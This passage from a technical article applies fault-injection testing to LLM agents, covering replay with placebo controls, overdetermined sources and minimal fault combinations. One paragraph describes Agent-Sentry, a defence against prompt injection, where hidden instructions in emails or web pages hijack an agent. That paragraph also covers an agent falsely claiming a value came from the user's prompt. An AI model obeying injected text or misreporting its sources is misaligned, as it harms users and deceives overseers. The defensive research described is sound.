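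The comparison with 2^100 overstates the method's advantage, because nobody would test every combination. Disabling 100 services one at a time takes only 100 experiments and should have found four of the first five failures, which were single faults. The method's real advantage is in finding failures that need more than one fault, as several of the 11 did. Testing every set of exactly four services out of 100 would take about 3.9 million experiments. The size of the advantage is unclear because the Netflix study, unlike the Molly experiments, did not include a random search of the same request.

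### What "covered the space" means

Alvaro and colleagues report that the search covered the space of failure scenarios for App Boot, meaning that every untested combination either contained a known failure or left intact a set of services that had produced a good response at least once. This is a weaker result than Molly finding no bugs.

Alvaro and Tymon acknowledge that the method assumes a system that succeeded once under certain faults will do so again. But a fallback that worked for a few users during a 30-second experiment could still collapse under full load, as Amazon's database did when all the caches failed. Alvaro and Tymon suggest that future versions represent redundancy with probabilities.

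The claim also covers only the faults that the tester can inject. Basiri and colleagues describe an experiment in which FIT made a service return errors and the rest of the system kept working. Netflix later had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. A service can fail in several ways from a caller's point of view, but FIT could imitate only one kind of error at each injection point.

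Many searches also limit the number of simultaneous faults. Tan and colleagues tested such limits on the shopping-cart page of Online Boutique, which they ran with four replicas.

| Most faults allowed at once | Experiments | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 0 |
| 3 | 338 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,360 | 7 |
| 5 | 4,507 | 7 |
| 6 | 18,919 | 7 |

A tester who limited the search to three faults would have finished it and concluded that the page was safe, while one who allowed six would have run almost 14 times as many experiments as necessary. *FastFI* starts with single faults and raises the limit as results come in, up to a maximum that the tester sets in advance.

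Coarse lineage can also produce too many candidates to test. If a request has four alternative paths with 30 calls each and no calls in common, a minimal cut takes one call from each path, so there are 30^4, or 810,000, of them. Alvaro and colleagues had this problem at Netflix and wanted to rank candidates by the likelihood of their faults, using records of how often components fail. A search that stops partway through such a ranking may well find the most important bugs, but it leaves the remaining candidates untested.

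Finally, the learned model soon goes out of date. Any team can release a version that removes a fallback, and the model will keep the old call graph until an experiment shows that the fallback is gone.

### How much traces vary between runs

Learning fallbacks from past traces works only if the same patterns recur. Two runs of a distributed system can differ simply because messages arrive in a different order, and the number of possible orders grows exponentially with the number of events.

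*Co-evolving Tracing and Fault Injection with Box of Pain* (Bittman, Miller and Alvaro, 2019) measured how many of these possibilities occur in practice. The tool, Box of Pain, records the requests that programs make to the operating system and determines which messages led to which events. It treats two runs as the same if every thread, or separate sequence of steps, performed the same steps in the same order and the threads communicated in the same way, even if the timing differed.

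The researchers ran the data store Redis 2,000 times in each of five configurations. In every configuration, a few patterns accounted for most of the runs, and many rare patterns accounted for the rest. Even in the two most variable configurations, which used four clients or simulated network congestion, about 300 patterns covered 99% of the runs. Giving each client more commands made little difference.

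This is encouraging for testers who must build a model from a limited number of traces. But Redis is a small system, and the runs varied mainly in timing. The experiment provides little evidence about how many fallbacks a system has, and a fallback that runs once in a thousand requests would appear only in rare traces. The researchers planned to connect Box of Pain to a lineage-driven search, which would let testers use the method on software without built-in tracing.

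Agents show a similar pattern on short tasks. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models on 19 tasks, ten times per task. Depending on the model, the runs produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences per task. The arguments passed to tools varied more than the choice of tools, but only variation in tool choice was associated with lower success. Netflix's definition of a class ignores order, so the runs would fall into even fewer classes.

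These figures probably understate the variation in current agents' work. The models were from 2025 or earlier, most tasks took only a few calls, and the simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call. An agent that makes hundreds of calls has many more chances to take a different route.

### Which conditions agents share

Like a Netflix call graph, an agent's trace doesn't show fallbacks that the run didn't use. In the revenue task, a tester has to disable the sales database (D) to learn whether the agent will fall back to the sales web service (H). The agent's closing message is also no more reliable than a "200 OK" status as evidence of success. A new model or a changed prompt can make old traces misleading, as a software release did at Netflix.

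Netflix's difficulty with replay also applies to agents outside a test environment. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on regression testing for agents, points out that rerunning an agent rarely reproduces its earlier steps, partly because its tools read external data that has since changed. Rerunning an agent that issues refunds or deletes files can also do harm.

A resettable sandbox, an isolated environment that the tester can return to a saved state, removes much of this difficulty. The tester can give the agent the same task from the same starting point as often as necessary, so there is no need for request classes or a classifier. No customer suffers when an experiment breaks something, and the tester can inspect the final state directly.

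The saved state has to include the memory of running programs as well as the files. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a faster way to save and restore sandboxes, reports that the existing tool Firecracker takes 0.2 to 2 seconds to snapshot a whole virtual machine and 0.12 to 0.7 seconds to restore it. Even this slower method adds little to an agent run that lasts minutes. *Planarian* (2026) extends saving and restoring to remote state and lets a tester fork an environment, so several experiments can start from the same point partway through a task.

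The sandbox needs working copies of tools, including some that the successful run never used, instead of a recording of earlier responses. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed list of responses is insufficient if the agent asks different questions, and a fault is likely to make it do so. A recording of the ordinary revenue run contains responses only from D and the rate service (R). Once D fails, the agent may query H or look for the exported file (F), and the recording contains no response from either.

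Resetting the environment doesn't guarantee that the model will make the same choices again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness, because small rounding differences depend on how the provider groups requests. A model that runs locally with a fixed random seed and handles one request at a time can repeat its outputs exactly. With a hosted model, the tester can reuse the recorded outputs up to the moment of the fault, so that every run reaches it with the same history. After that, the model generates new outputs, so it may find a fallback in one run and miss it in the next.

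## Which tool calls an agent's success depended on

A fault search starts with a clause that lists what one successful run needed. Molly derives that list from the program's rules, and Netflix used every service in a request's call graph. For an agent, the tester has only an ordered list of tool calls and has to work out which ones the success depended on.

### Order, reuse and dependence

Suppose the revenue agent makes four calls. It lists a directory, opens a help page that names the table of sales data, gets $1,840,000 from the sales database (D), and gets an exchange rate of 0.92 from the rate service (R). It then reports €1,692,800. We might infer three relations between a call and the outcome from the trace of this run.

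| Relation | Meaning | Calls in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The call came before the answer | All four |
| Reuse | Part of the result reappears in a later argument or in the answer | The help page, whose table name appears in the query to D |
| Dependence | The outcome would have been different without the call | Unknown from the trace |

D and R show no reuse because the model did the multiplication itself. If it had called a calculator, both numbers would have appeared in that call's arguments.

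A fault can prevent an agent's success only by removing something that success depended on, so a fault search has to identify those dependencies. When an agent reuses the result of a tool call, that suggests its success depended on the call but doesn't prove it, because the agent may have copied a figure it could easily have found elsewhere. A result can also influence what the agent does without any of its words reappearing.

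*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers trace agents' behaviour. It distinguishes between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence justifies the outcome. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action that no evidence justifies. A fault search is concerned with what influenced the outcome, whether or not the information was true.

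### Recording where each argument came from

The most direct way to record reuse is to have the agent report it during the run. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) does this to defend agents against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page hijack the agent. For every argument of every tool call, the system stores the argument's name, value, sources and a label (verbatim, derived or generated). A source is either the user's prompt or an earlier call, and each source that is an earlier call becomes an edge in a graph. If the revenue agent used a calculator, for example, an edge labelled "verbatim" would run from the query of D to the calculator's argument 1840000.

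To collect this information, Agent-Sentry adds instructions to the agent's prompt and two required fields to each tool's arguments, then removes the fields before the tool runs. Sequeira and colleagues do not fully trust what the agent reports, so one of their checks searches the text of earlier untrusted results for each value. This catches an agent that says an account number came from the user's prompt when it came from an email. The check works only for copied values, because a converted or summed number does not match the earlier text.

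The graph also stops at the last tool call because the recorded trace leaves out the agent's final response. This suits a system that blocks harmful actions, but the revenue agent's outcome is its final response.

*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed runs, uses rules to add edges instead. A tool's response depends on its call, and a reasoning step depends on the previous one and on any observations it refers to. These rules need no self-reports, but they miss an observation's influence on the reasoning if the reasoning doesn't mention that observation.

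### Matching the answer to its sources

Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, trace the answer itself and don't involve the agent. Their system compares each sentence of the output with each input document, including the user's request, web pages, tool results and memory. Within each document, it finds the stretch of words closest in meaning to the sentence. It then credits the document with the best match, in proportion to how similar the two passages are, and assigns the rest to the model's own knowledge:

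model's share = 1 − credit given to the inputs

In one recorded session, the system attributed 66% of a sentence to a tool result that listed files and 34% to the model. The 34% reflects how much the sentence differs from its best match, not what the model knew, so heavily paraphrasing a tool result would raise the model's share just as real recall would.

Hou and colleagues tested the system on Chinese-language answers from three models, with 63 to 70 sentences per model. It identified the right type of source (the user's request, the web or the model) for 66 to 79% of sentences. Its main error was confusing web pages with the user's question. In seven of ten longer replayed sessions, it named the question as the source so consistently that it never identified the relevant web page.

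The revenue task would probably cause the same error. A sentence that reports last quarter's revenue in euros closely resembles the request for that figure, but its number matches neither D's result nor R's.

### Too many links or too few

A model reads its whole context before each step, so any earlier result could have influenced the next call. A graph of every possible influence would link each call to every later one. A run of 100 calls would have 4,950 links, and all 100 calls would belong to a single support. The resulting clause would rule out only the combination with no faults, as Netflix's call graphs did.

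Security researchers call a similar problem label creep. Wang, Li and Tian note in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) that if every output inherits the lowest trust level among its inputs, one untrusted web page can taint the rest of the run and make the defence block too much.

Matching text produces a sparser graph, but it creates false links and misses true ones. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, tried matching numbers and quoted phrases to link passages to the facts they establish. Only 21% of the links were correct, and the method missed about a third of the true ones. A number such as "41%" can appear in many places with unrelated meanings.

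For a fault search, leaving out a call that mattered is worse than including one that didn't. An extra call in a clause may waste an experiment, but a missing call breaks the premise of complete lineage, and the tester may never disable that call. It is therefore safer to start with too many calls and remove them as evidence comes in.

Other successful runs provide some of that evidence with little extra work. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes running several agents on the same task and treating the tools that appear in every successful trace as critical. This comparison is more reliable for ruling tools out than for showing that they are critical. If one agent succeeds without listing the directory, the task doesn't require that step. But agents may all use a tool out of habit, or the tool may have a substitute that none of them needed. For example, as long as D works,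 every trace might include D and none might include the sales web service (H).

### Deleting a result and replaying the run

The direct test of dependence is to remove something from the run and see whether the outcome changes. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey, rank this kind of evidence above records of data flow. They define the contribution of an event *e* to a run *τ* as

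ΔU(*e*) = U(*τ*) − U(*τ* without *e*)

where U scores the outcome, and the agent redoes everything after the deletion.

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) applied this test to an agent answering questions that required facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent could search up to four times and saw at most ten passages per search. For every passage the agent had read across 1,000 questions, the researchers deleted that passage, kept the earlier part of the run unchanged and let the agent continue. Dropping 74 runs that had finished in a single turn left 23,322 observations.

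They scored each deletion on three effects: whether the final answer got worse, whether the next search found less of the relevant evidence, and whether the agent needed more turns. They rescaled each effect to between 0 and 1 and added the three together. A deletion that changed nothing scored 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, so they counted a passage as causally useful if deleting it scored above 1.4. They also measured the passage's static usefulness by giving a model only the question and that passage and checking whether the answer improved.

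The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.026, which means that they were practically unrelated.

| | Deleting it hurt the run | Deleting it did not hurt the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful by itself** | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| **Not useful by itself** | 35.7% | 61.0% |

The researchers call the 35.7% bridge documents. In one case, the agent had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. It found a passage that identified Linda Lingle as the sixth governor but didn't mention her party, then searched for her name and found the party. By contrast, another passage about Lingle's party would help a new reader but make no difference to an agent that already knew her party.

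A tester who kept only the calls whose results contained part of the answer would leave out the search that found Lingle's name. Matching text in results with text in later queries can recover some of these links between calls. In the same experiment, names and other entities that distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for entities found only in irrelevant passages.

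The 35.7% adds little information because it is about what we would expect if the two properties were unrelated. Only 3.3% of passages were useful by themselves and 36.9% were causally useful, so the expected share of bridge documents would be 96.7% × 36.9%, or about 35.6%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point this out and treat the lack of correlation as the main result. They also repeated the analysis with two scores that search engines use to rank passages, using only the 9,600 observations on which the two scores agreed. The correlation was again close to zero, and the bridge share was 27.2%.

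All the runs used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a stronger agent might recover from a missing passage more often. The combined score also counts a passage as useful if deleting it only made the agent take an extra turn. A fault search would count only the change in the final answer.

The lack of a control is a more serious problem for using the method to find dependence. The agent's final answers were slightly better on average after a deletion than before it, so some of the apparent dependence may only reflect the fact that any change to a model's input can alter the rest of a run. The researchers would have needed comparison runs with a harmless change to measure that effect.

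### Comparing with a placebo

The test in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) starts from failed runs by agents working in a simulated back office of an online retailer. A second model reads a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a different action. The test restores the environment to its state just before that step, executes the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times. As a placebo control, the test repeats the procedure at the same step with the agent's original action.

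causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Canale and Soulis used only runs that failed consistently. The agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, and succeed in at most 20% of restarts from just before its first irreversible action. As a placebo, they restarted these runs at a random step and changed nothing, and the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, a useless diagnosis would get credit for those successes.

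One run failed after 44 steps because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The diagnosing models proposed several repairs, including these:

| Step | New action | Successes, new action | Successes, placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| 42 | Issue a different refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |
| 43 | Send a corrected email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |

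The placebo's success rate varied even between neighbouring steps, so a change and its placebo must restart at the same step. Restarting at step 42 let the agent rewrite the faulty email, while restarting at step 43 repeated it. Restarting at step 34 also let the agent rewrite the email, but the agent never succeeded from there. With only five continuations, some of the variation is probably chance.

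To test whether a successful run depended on a tool result, the tester would delete the result and let the agent continue several times, then let it continue several times with the result in place. One continuation of each kind is weak evidence. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time with or without the result, then in 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2) the run with the result will succeed and the run without it will fail, which looks like dependence. If deleting the result instead lowers the success rate to 40%, the same pattern will appear in only 48% of pairs (0.8 × 0.6), so the tester will miss the dependence slightly more than half the time.

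Five continuations with the result and five without it are better but still leave doubt. If deleting the result has no effect and five of the ten runs succeed, at least four of the successes will be among the runs that kept the result about 10% of the time. All five will be among them only 0.4% of the time.

A single alternative continuation can be enough when a method only needs to be right on average. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train software agents by comparing each run with one alternative continuation at each of up to four steps. Each comparison is noisy, but training averages over 24,000 runs. A tester who wants to know whether success in one task depended on one call has to repeat the comparison.

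*Causal Agent Replay* identifies another source of error. When an agent redoes one step, it also redoes every later step. An early, irrelevant step can therefore seem important because redoing it gives the agent another chance at the step that decided the outcome. The paper's remedy is to choose the latest step that has a clear effect. A placebo at the same step also avoids the problem, because the agent redoes the later steps in both sets of runs.

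### What to delete and for how long

Deleting a result from the conversation is different from disabling the tool that produced it. If the tester deletes the figure from tool D but leaves D running, the agent will probably query D again and succeed. The agent may still need D even though it evidently didn't need that particular call.

*EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), a test of how safely agents act when evidence is missing, hides a chosen fact in every tool response for the whole run, so repeating a call cannot bring the fact back. It hides single facts instead of whole responses because a response may also contain details the agent needs to act at all, such as an amount or a recipient. A fault search can likewise keep D unavailable until the run ends.

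How a deletion looks to the agent also affects the result. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) compared two ways of removing tool output from the histories of software agents. One replaced the output with an explicit notice, and the other removed individual tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The agents sometimes mistook the remaining fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them. With half the tool output gone, one agent got stuck in loops in 67 runs when it saw fragments, compared with eight when it saw notices. A tester who deletes text carelessly may mistake this confusion for dependence on the deleted output, so a realistic error message from the tool is a cleaner intervention.

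### Errors, retries and checks

The role of some calls is easy to misread even when the tester deletes them cleanly. Suppose the revenue agent first asks H for the figure. H returns an error message saying that the totals have moved to an exported file (F), and the agent then uses the shell (S) to open F. A graph built only from successful calls would omit the call to H because it failed, but without the error message the agent might never have found F.

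The type of fault in H matters because the agent learns about F from H's refusal message. If the tester makes H time out instead, the agent sees no message and may not find F. The clause for this path should therefore include a timeout of H, along with faults in F, S and R.

Retries cause the opposite problem by making a call look more important than it was. Suppose D reports a lock and the agent succeeds by sending the same query again. Only the second call supplied the figure the answer needed, but if that result were lost, the agent could send the query a third time. The outcome may depend on D without depending on any single call to D, so the tester should group calls by the resource they use and disable the resource.

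An agent may also check a result it already has. Suppose D returns the total, and the agent then calls H for the same total and finds that the two match. Deleting H's result leaves the answer unchanged. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, measures a call's value as the outcome after the call minus the outcome before it, so a check that confirms a correct answer has a value of zero.

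A reward of zero may be sensible for an unnecessary call, but it would mislead a fault search. The check shows that H also contains the revenue figure, so the run might still have succeeded using H if D had failed. Deleting the directory listing would change nothing either, but the listing doesn't contain the figure. The tester has to distinguish redundant results like H from useless ones like the listing.

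### When two sources each suffice

After the check, the agent has the revenue figure from both D and H. We ignore the exported file here and assume the tester can keep each source unavailable for the rest of the run.

| Sources removed | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Correct |
| D | Correct |
| H | Correct |
| D and H | Fails |

A tester who removed one source at a time would conclude that the outcome depended on neither. This is overdetermination, in which each of two causes is enough to produce the result. The usual "but-for" test of causation, under which something is a cause only if the result would not have happened without it, fails in such cases. Any fallback that can do the whole job creates the same situation, so testing one deletion at a time is least reliable in the most fault-tolerant systems.

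*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) built this situation into a simulated payment system. In 70 episodes, an agent lost money because of two message-delivery faults, either of which was enough to cause the loss. Repairing one message at a time never identified the cause, because the other fault still produced the loss. Searching for the smallest set of messages that prevented the loss when repaired together identified the cause every time.

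The setting partly explains the perfect score. Sharma's agents were fixed procedures instead of language models, so every replay was exact, and no set had to include more than two messages. The example also has two causes of failure, where the revenue task has two sources of success, but the same logic applies.

Yuan and colleagues found the same effect with language models that answered questions about long documents. Such documents often repeat a fact, for instance in a chart and in the text beside it. The researchers gave each model six pages that stated the required fact at least twice. They first hid the location a benchmark listed as the source, and then hid every location where they had found the fact. The table shows how many originally correct answers remained correct.

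| Model | Listed location hidden | All known locations hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Depending on the model, 41 to 56% of the correct answers survived the first test but failed the second. A tester who hid only the listed location would have missed all these dependences. As a control, the researchers hid random lines covering the same area, and only 3.7 to 10.1% of answers changed. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, but the effect was large for all four models. Some answers survived both tests, in some cases because the value was still visible in a figure or logo. A model may also answer from memory.

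Yuan and colleagues point out that none of these deletions shows which copy the model read. A fault search works without that information, because if D and H can each supply the revenue figure, the agent can survive the loss of either one, whichever it used the first time.

### Why a credit score is not enough

Many methods summarise dependence by giving each call or agent a share of the credit. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one call or agent at a time and measures the loss. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that this method fails when agents are redundant. If every agent in a team has an identical clone, the clone does the work of any agent that is removed, so each agent gets little or no credit.

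The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles redundancy better. It adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each contributes when it is added. Sharma and *Causal Agent Replay* both use it to divide responsibility among causes that interact. But a fault search requires knowing how the causes combine, and their shares of responsibility don't show that.

| Situation | Shapley shares | Clauses | Does losing D alone prevent the outcome? |
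|---|---|---|---|
| D and H each suffice | D ½, H ½ | D ∧ H | No |
| D and R are both needed | D ½, R ½ | D ∨ R | Yes |

In the top row, D contributes everything if it joins before H and nothing if it joins after. In the bottom row, D contributes nothing if it joins before R and everything if it joins after. D's average contribution is one half in both rows, even though the agent can succeed without D only in the top row.

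### Testing deletions in sets

The tester therefore has to delete results in sets, but testing every set is as impractical as testing every combination of faults. Grouping results that contain the same fact reduces the work. In the revenue run with the check, the tester would group D and H and remove both. If the agent fails more often than in the placebo runs, the outcome depended on the group. The tester then restores only D, and separately only H. If the agent succeeds in both cases, either result is sufficient, provided that R still works.

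The grouping has to be fairly complete, because an overlooked copy can make a necessary fact look unnecessary. A deletion that has no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one that does. Yuan and colleagues tried to find repeated facts automatically. Matching key numbers and phrases found 88% of the pages with copies, but only 25% of the pages it selected contained one. When a model also checked each match, 68% of the selected pages were right, but the method found only 55% of the copies. Hiding just those copies still achieved 78% of the effect of hiding every annotated copy.

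For the revenue run with the check, testing in sets gives two supports, {D, R} and {H, R}. A tester who read the trace as a single path would have written one support, {D, H, R}, and would have expected losing D or H alone to stop the agent. The exported file, the shell and the configuration file appear in neither support, because the agent had no reason to use them while its first choices worked.

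## Finding the smallest fault combinations that leave an agent no path

If a tester knew every support in the revenue task, they could calculate which fault combinations would stop the agent without running it again. The agent can get the revenue figure from the sales database (D), the sales web service (H) or the exported file (F), which it can read only through the shell (S). It can get the exchange rate from the rate service (R) or the configuration file (C). Three ways to get the figure and two ways to get the rate make six supports:

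{D, R}, {D, C}, {H, R}, {H, C}, {F, S, R}, {F, S, C}

### Minimal cuts as hitting sets

A minimal cut is what mathematicians call a minimal hitting set of the supports. It shares at least one member with every support, and removing any member would leave some support untouched. With one clause per support, the formula is:

(D ∨ R) ∧ (D ∨ C) ∧ (H ∨ R) ∧ (H ∨ C) ∧ (F ∨ S ∨ R) ∧ (F ∨ S ∨ C)

If R and C both fail, every clause is true, because each contains one of them. If either still works, the agent has an exchange rate, so the faults must remove every source of the revenue figure. For that, D, H, and either F or S must fail. The three minimal cuts are {R, C}, {D, H, F} and {D, H, S}.

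A minimal cut can be larger than another cut. {D, H, F} has more faults than {R, C}, but it is still minimal because all three of its faults are necessary. Of the 64 combinations of the six faults, 25 contain at least one minimal cut and the other 39 leave the agent a path.

Each variable in the formula means "this fault occurs", and none is negated, because a path breaks only when something it needs fails. Formulas like this are called monotone. If the tester may inject every fault, a monotone formula always has a solution. Adding a fault to a cut always gives another cut, so the three minimal cuts describe all 25 combinations. Small solutions are harder to find, because finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

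Agents can break this rule. Suppose again that the agent learns about F only from H's error message, and that D is down. If H returns an outdated total without an error, the agent reports a wrong answer. If H also refuses connections, the agent reads the error message, opens F and gets the right answer, so the extra fault makes the run succeed. An exact clause for this path would need a term for "H does not refuse".

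### Nine runs instead of 64

In practice, the tester starts with one successful run and has to discover the other supports. *SSCBench* injects a fault into a task only after the same agent configuration has solved it without faults. A search for fault combinations must also start from a fault-free success, because a failed run has no supports to break.

The search below assumes that the agent looks for the revenue figure in D, then H, then F, and for the rate in R, then C. It makes no mistakes, and whenever a source returns an error, it tries the next one until none remain. The search also assumes that each fault lasts for the whole run and affects only the resource the tester chose.

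| Run | Faults injected | Result | Minimal cuts left to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Succeeds with D, R | {D}, {R} |
| 2 | D | Succeeds with H, R | {R}, {D, H} |
| 3 | R | Succeeds with D, C | {D, R}, {D, H}, {R, C} |
| 4 | D, R | Succeeds with H, C | {D, H}, {R, C} |
| 5 | D, H | Succeeds with F, S, R | {R, C}, {D, H, R}, {D, H, F}, {D, H, S} |
| 6 | D, H, R | Succeeds with F, S, C | {R, C}, {D, H, F}, {D, H, S} |
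| 7 | R, C | Fails | {D, H, F}, {D, H, S} |
| 8 | D, H, F | Fails | {D, H, S} |
| 9 | D, H, S | Fails | None |

The tester could have injected {R, C} earlier, but the total would still be nine. Each injected set breaks all the known supports, so a run that survives must have used a new one. Each run that fails confirms a minimal cut, because every fault in the set is the only one blocking some known path. If each surviving run reveals one support and includes nothing superfluous, then:

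number of runs = supports + minimal cuts = 6 + 3 = 9

This number can still grow quickly. With ten single-resource sources for the figure and ten for the rate, there would be 100 supports and two minimal cuts, so the search would take 102 runs. That is far fewer than the 1,048,576 possible fault combinations, but still a lot of agent runs.

Run 4 is needed even though H and C had each worked already, because the formula contains only whole paths and doesn't show that the figure and the rate are separate needs. A tester could finish in seven runs by assuming that any source of the figure works with any source of the rate. But that assumption would hide any case where an agent runs out of turns because it has to replace two sources.

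Testing every set of up to three faults would take 41 runs, plus the run with no faults. Random selection would find a failure quickly, because 25 of the 64 combinations cause one. But 22 of those 25 include unnecessary faults, so the tester would have to remove faults one at a time to learn which ones mattered.

A real agent is less reliable, and one failed run can make the search miss real cuts. In Kraishan's tests, agents recovered in only 39.9% of trials when a tool was missing. If the revenue agent recovered at that rate, a single run with D disabled would fail about 60% of the time. After a failure, the tester would wrongly record {D} as a confirmed cut and skip every larger set that contains D, including the real cuts {D, H, F} and {D, H, S}. With five runs, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 8%. One correct result is enough to show that a path exists, but confirming a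 cut takes repeated failures and a comparison with runs without the fault.

### What it costs to list the cuts

The revenue formula is easy to solve by hand, but longer ones can take a computer days. Tan and colleagues gave Z3, a general-purpose solver from Microsoft, a formula for four alternative paths with 30 calls each. It took more than 164,661 seconds (about 46 hours), compared with about 5,800 seconds for 20 calls per path. Z3 returns one solution at a time, so to find another, the tester has to add a clause that excludes the last one and run the solver again. When the paths have little in common, there are a great many solutions to exclude.

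FastFI replaces Z3 with a depth-first search, which follows one choice as far as it can before trying another. The search picks the first clause not yet true, chooses a fault from it, and crosses off every clause that contains that fault. In the revenue formula, choosing D crosses off the first two clauses, and choosing H crosses off the next two. Either F or S then crosses off the rest, which gives {D, H, F} and {D, H, S}. The search then goes back and tries R in place of D, which leads to {R, C}. It also reaches {R, D, C}, but a final check rejects this set because R and C are enough without D.

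The program saves time by using the bits of a single number to track which clauses remain, and by abandoning sets that exceed a size limit. In simulated systems with few shared calls, it took 0.28 seconds on average, while Z3 took 1,834 seconds.

One shortcut in the published algorithm can make it miss cuts. For each set of remaining clauses, the program records the fewest faults needed to reach it, and discards any larger set of faults that leaves the same clauses. In the formula (B ∨ A) ∧ (A ∨ C) ∧ (X ∨ Y), choosing A leaves only the last clause, and so does choosing both B and C. If the program tries A first, it discards {B, C} and never lists {B, C, X}, which is also a minimal cut.

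Tan and colleagues found that FastFI cut the average total time across their demonstration applications by 76.12% compared with IntelliFI, the fastest of three earlier methods, which they had to rebuild from published descriptions. The average number of injections fell from 604 to 163, mainly because FastFI discards old candidates whenever it finds a new path. Faster solving accounted for only about 13% of the time saved. The percentage saved was much smaller for simple requests, about 25% for some. An agent run takes longer than a web request, so avoiding unnecessary runs should matter even more for agents.

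FastFI also saves runs by raising its limit on simultaneous faults as it searches. It needed an average of 163 injections, while the same program with a fixed limit needed 517.

As printed, however, the algorithm would miss two of the three cuts in the revenue task. It raises the limit only if a run has just revealed a new path and the solver then finds no candidate of the current size. {R, C} breaks every path, so once the limit is two, the solver finds a candidate each time a run reveals a new path, and the limit stays at two. The program would confirm {R, C}, run out of candidates and stop without testing any set of three. The experiments could not expose this problem because all the failures in a given application needed the same number of faults, one for each copy of a service. The tester can avoid the problem by also raising the limit whenever the candidates run out.

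### Which cuts to test first

A search may produce more cuts than the tester can run, so the tester could start with the most likely ones. If faults are independent, the probability of a cut is the product of the probabilities of its faults. Suppose D is unavailable 1% of the time, H 2%, F 5%, S 0.1%, R 3% and C 0.5%.

| Cut | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| {R, C} | 0.03 × 0.005 | 0.015% |
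| {D, H, F} | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.001% |
| {D, H, S} | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.001 | 0.00002% |

The smallest cut is the most likely with these probabilities, but if C were missing only once in a million runs, {R, C} would be the least likely of the three.

Testers have to get the probabilities from their own records. Iannillo and colleagues measured how common each kind of failure is among public reports, and explicit errors that persist make up 65.6% of their profile. That figure helps a tester decide what kind of fault to inject into D, but not whether D fails more often than H.

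After confirming the cuts, the tester can use the same mathematics to decide what to repair. Tan and colleagues turn each cut into a clause and look for resources that appear in as many clauses as possible, within a budget. For the revenue task, the formula is (R ∨ C) ∧ (D ∨ H ∨ F) ∧ (D ∨ H ∨ S), where each letter now means "make this resource reliable". Choosing D and R satisfies every clause and keeps the path {D, R} working at all times. The formula's minimal solutions are exactly the six original supports.

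### What a fault variable should stand for

Each letter in the revenue formula stands for a resource, but a tester could use one variable per call or per tool instead. The choice affects which paths the search finds.

| Variable | Example of a fault | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| One call | The first query to D returns an error | Repeat the query, which adds another variable |
| One tool | The database-query tool always returns an error | Reach D from the shell with a command-line program |
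| One resource | The database server stops | Use a source that doesn't need the server |

Variables that each represent a single call are useful for testing retries, but if an agent can query D 20 times, the tester would need 20 of them to block its access. Variables that represent tools are useful for questions about permissions, such as what happens if an administrator removes the query tool. For outages, a variable should normally represent the resource behind the tools.

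Finding the smallest fault combinations requires knowing which resources the tools share. Suppose D and H look like separate sources, but H reads its totals from B, the database server that D also uses. Every path through D or H then needs B, so the supports become {D, B, R}, {D, B, C}, {H, B, R}, {H, B, C}, {F, S, R} and {F, S, C}. The original three cuts are still minimal, but {B, F} and {B, S} join them. Two faults, instead of three, can now cut the agent off from every source of the revenue figure.

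Tan and colleagues repeat an example from the delivery company DoorDash that shows how much independence matters. If each of two paths works 90% of the time and their failures are independent, at least one works 99% of the time. If both depend on the same component, which works only 90% of the time, the second path can't raise reliability above 90%. Likewise, the probability calculated for {D, H, F} would be far too low if D and H usually failed together.

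A tester who makes only the query tool return an error will never discover B, because H will keep working. If the tester stops the server instead, H will fail too, and its error will appear in the trace of a run where only D was supposed to fail. So it helps to inject some faults as far down as possible and watch for unexpected errors elsewhere.

Two resources may share one kind of fault but not another. If F is a copy that the company exports from B every night, the agent can still read F when B is down. But if B contained a wrong total at the last export, F contains it too. So the tester may need separate variables for "B is unavailable" and "B holds wrong data".

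### How long the fault lasts

A variable also has to specify how long the fault lasts. If D is unavailable for one second, an agent that waits will succeed but one that retries immediately may not, so whether the fault is a cut depends on how long the agent waits before retrying.

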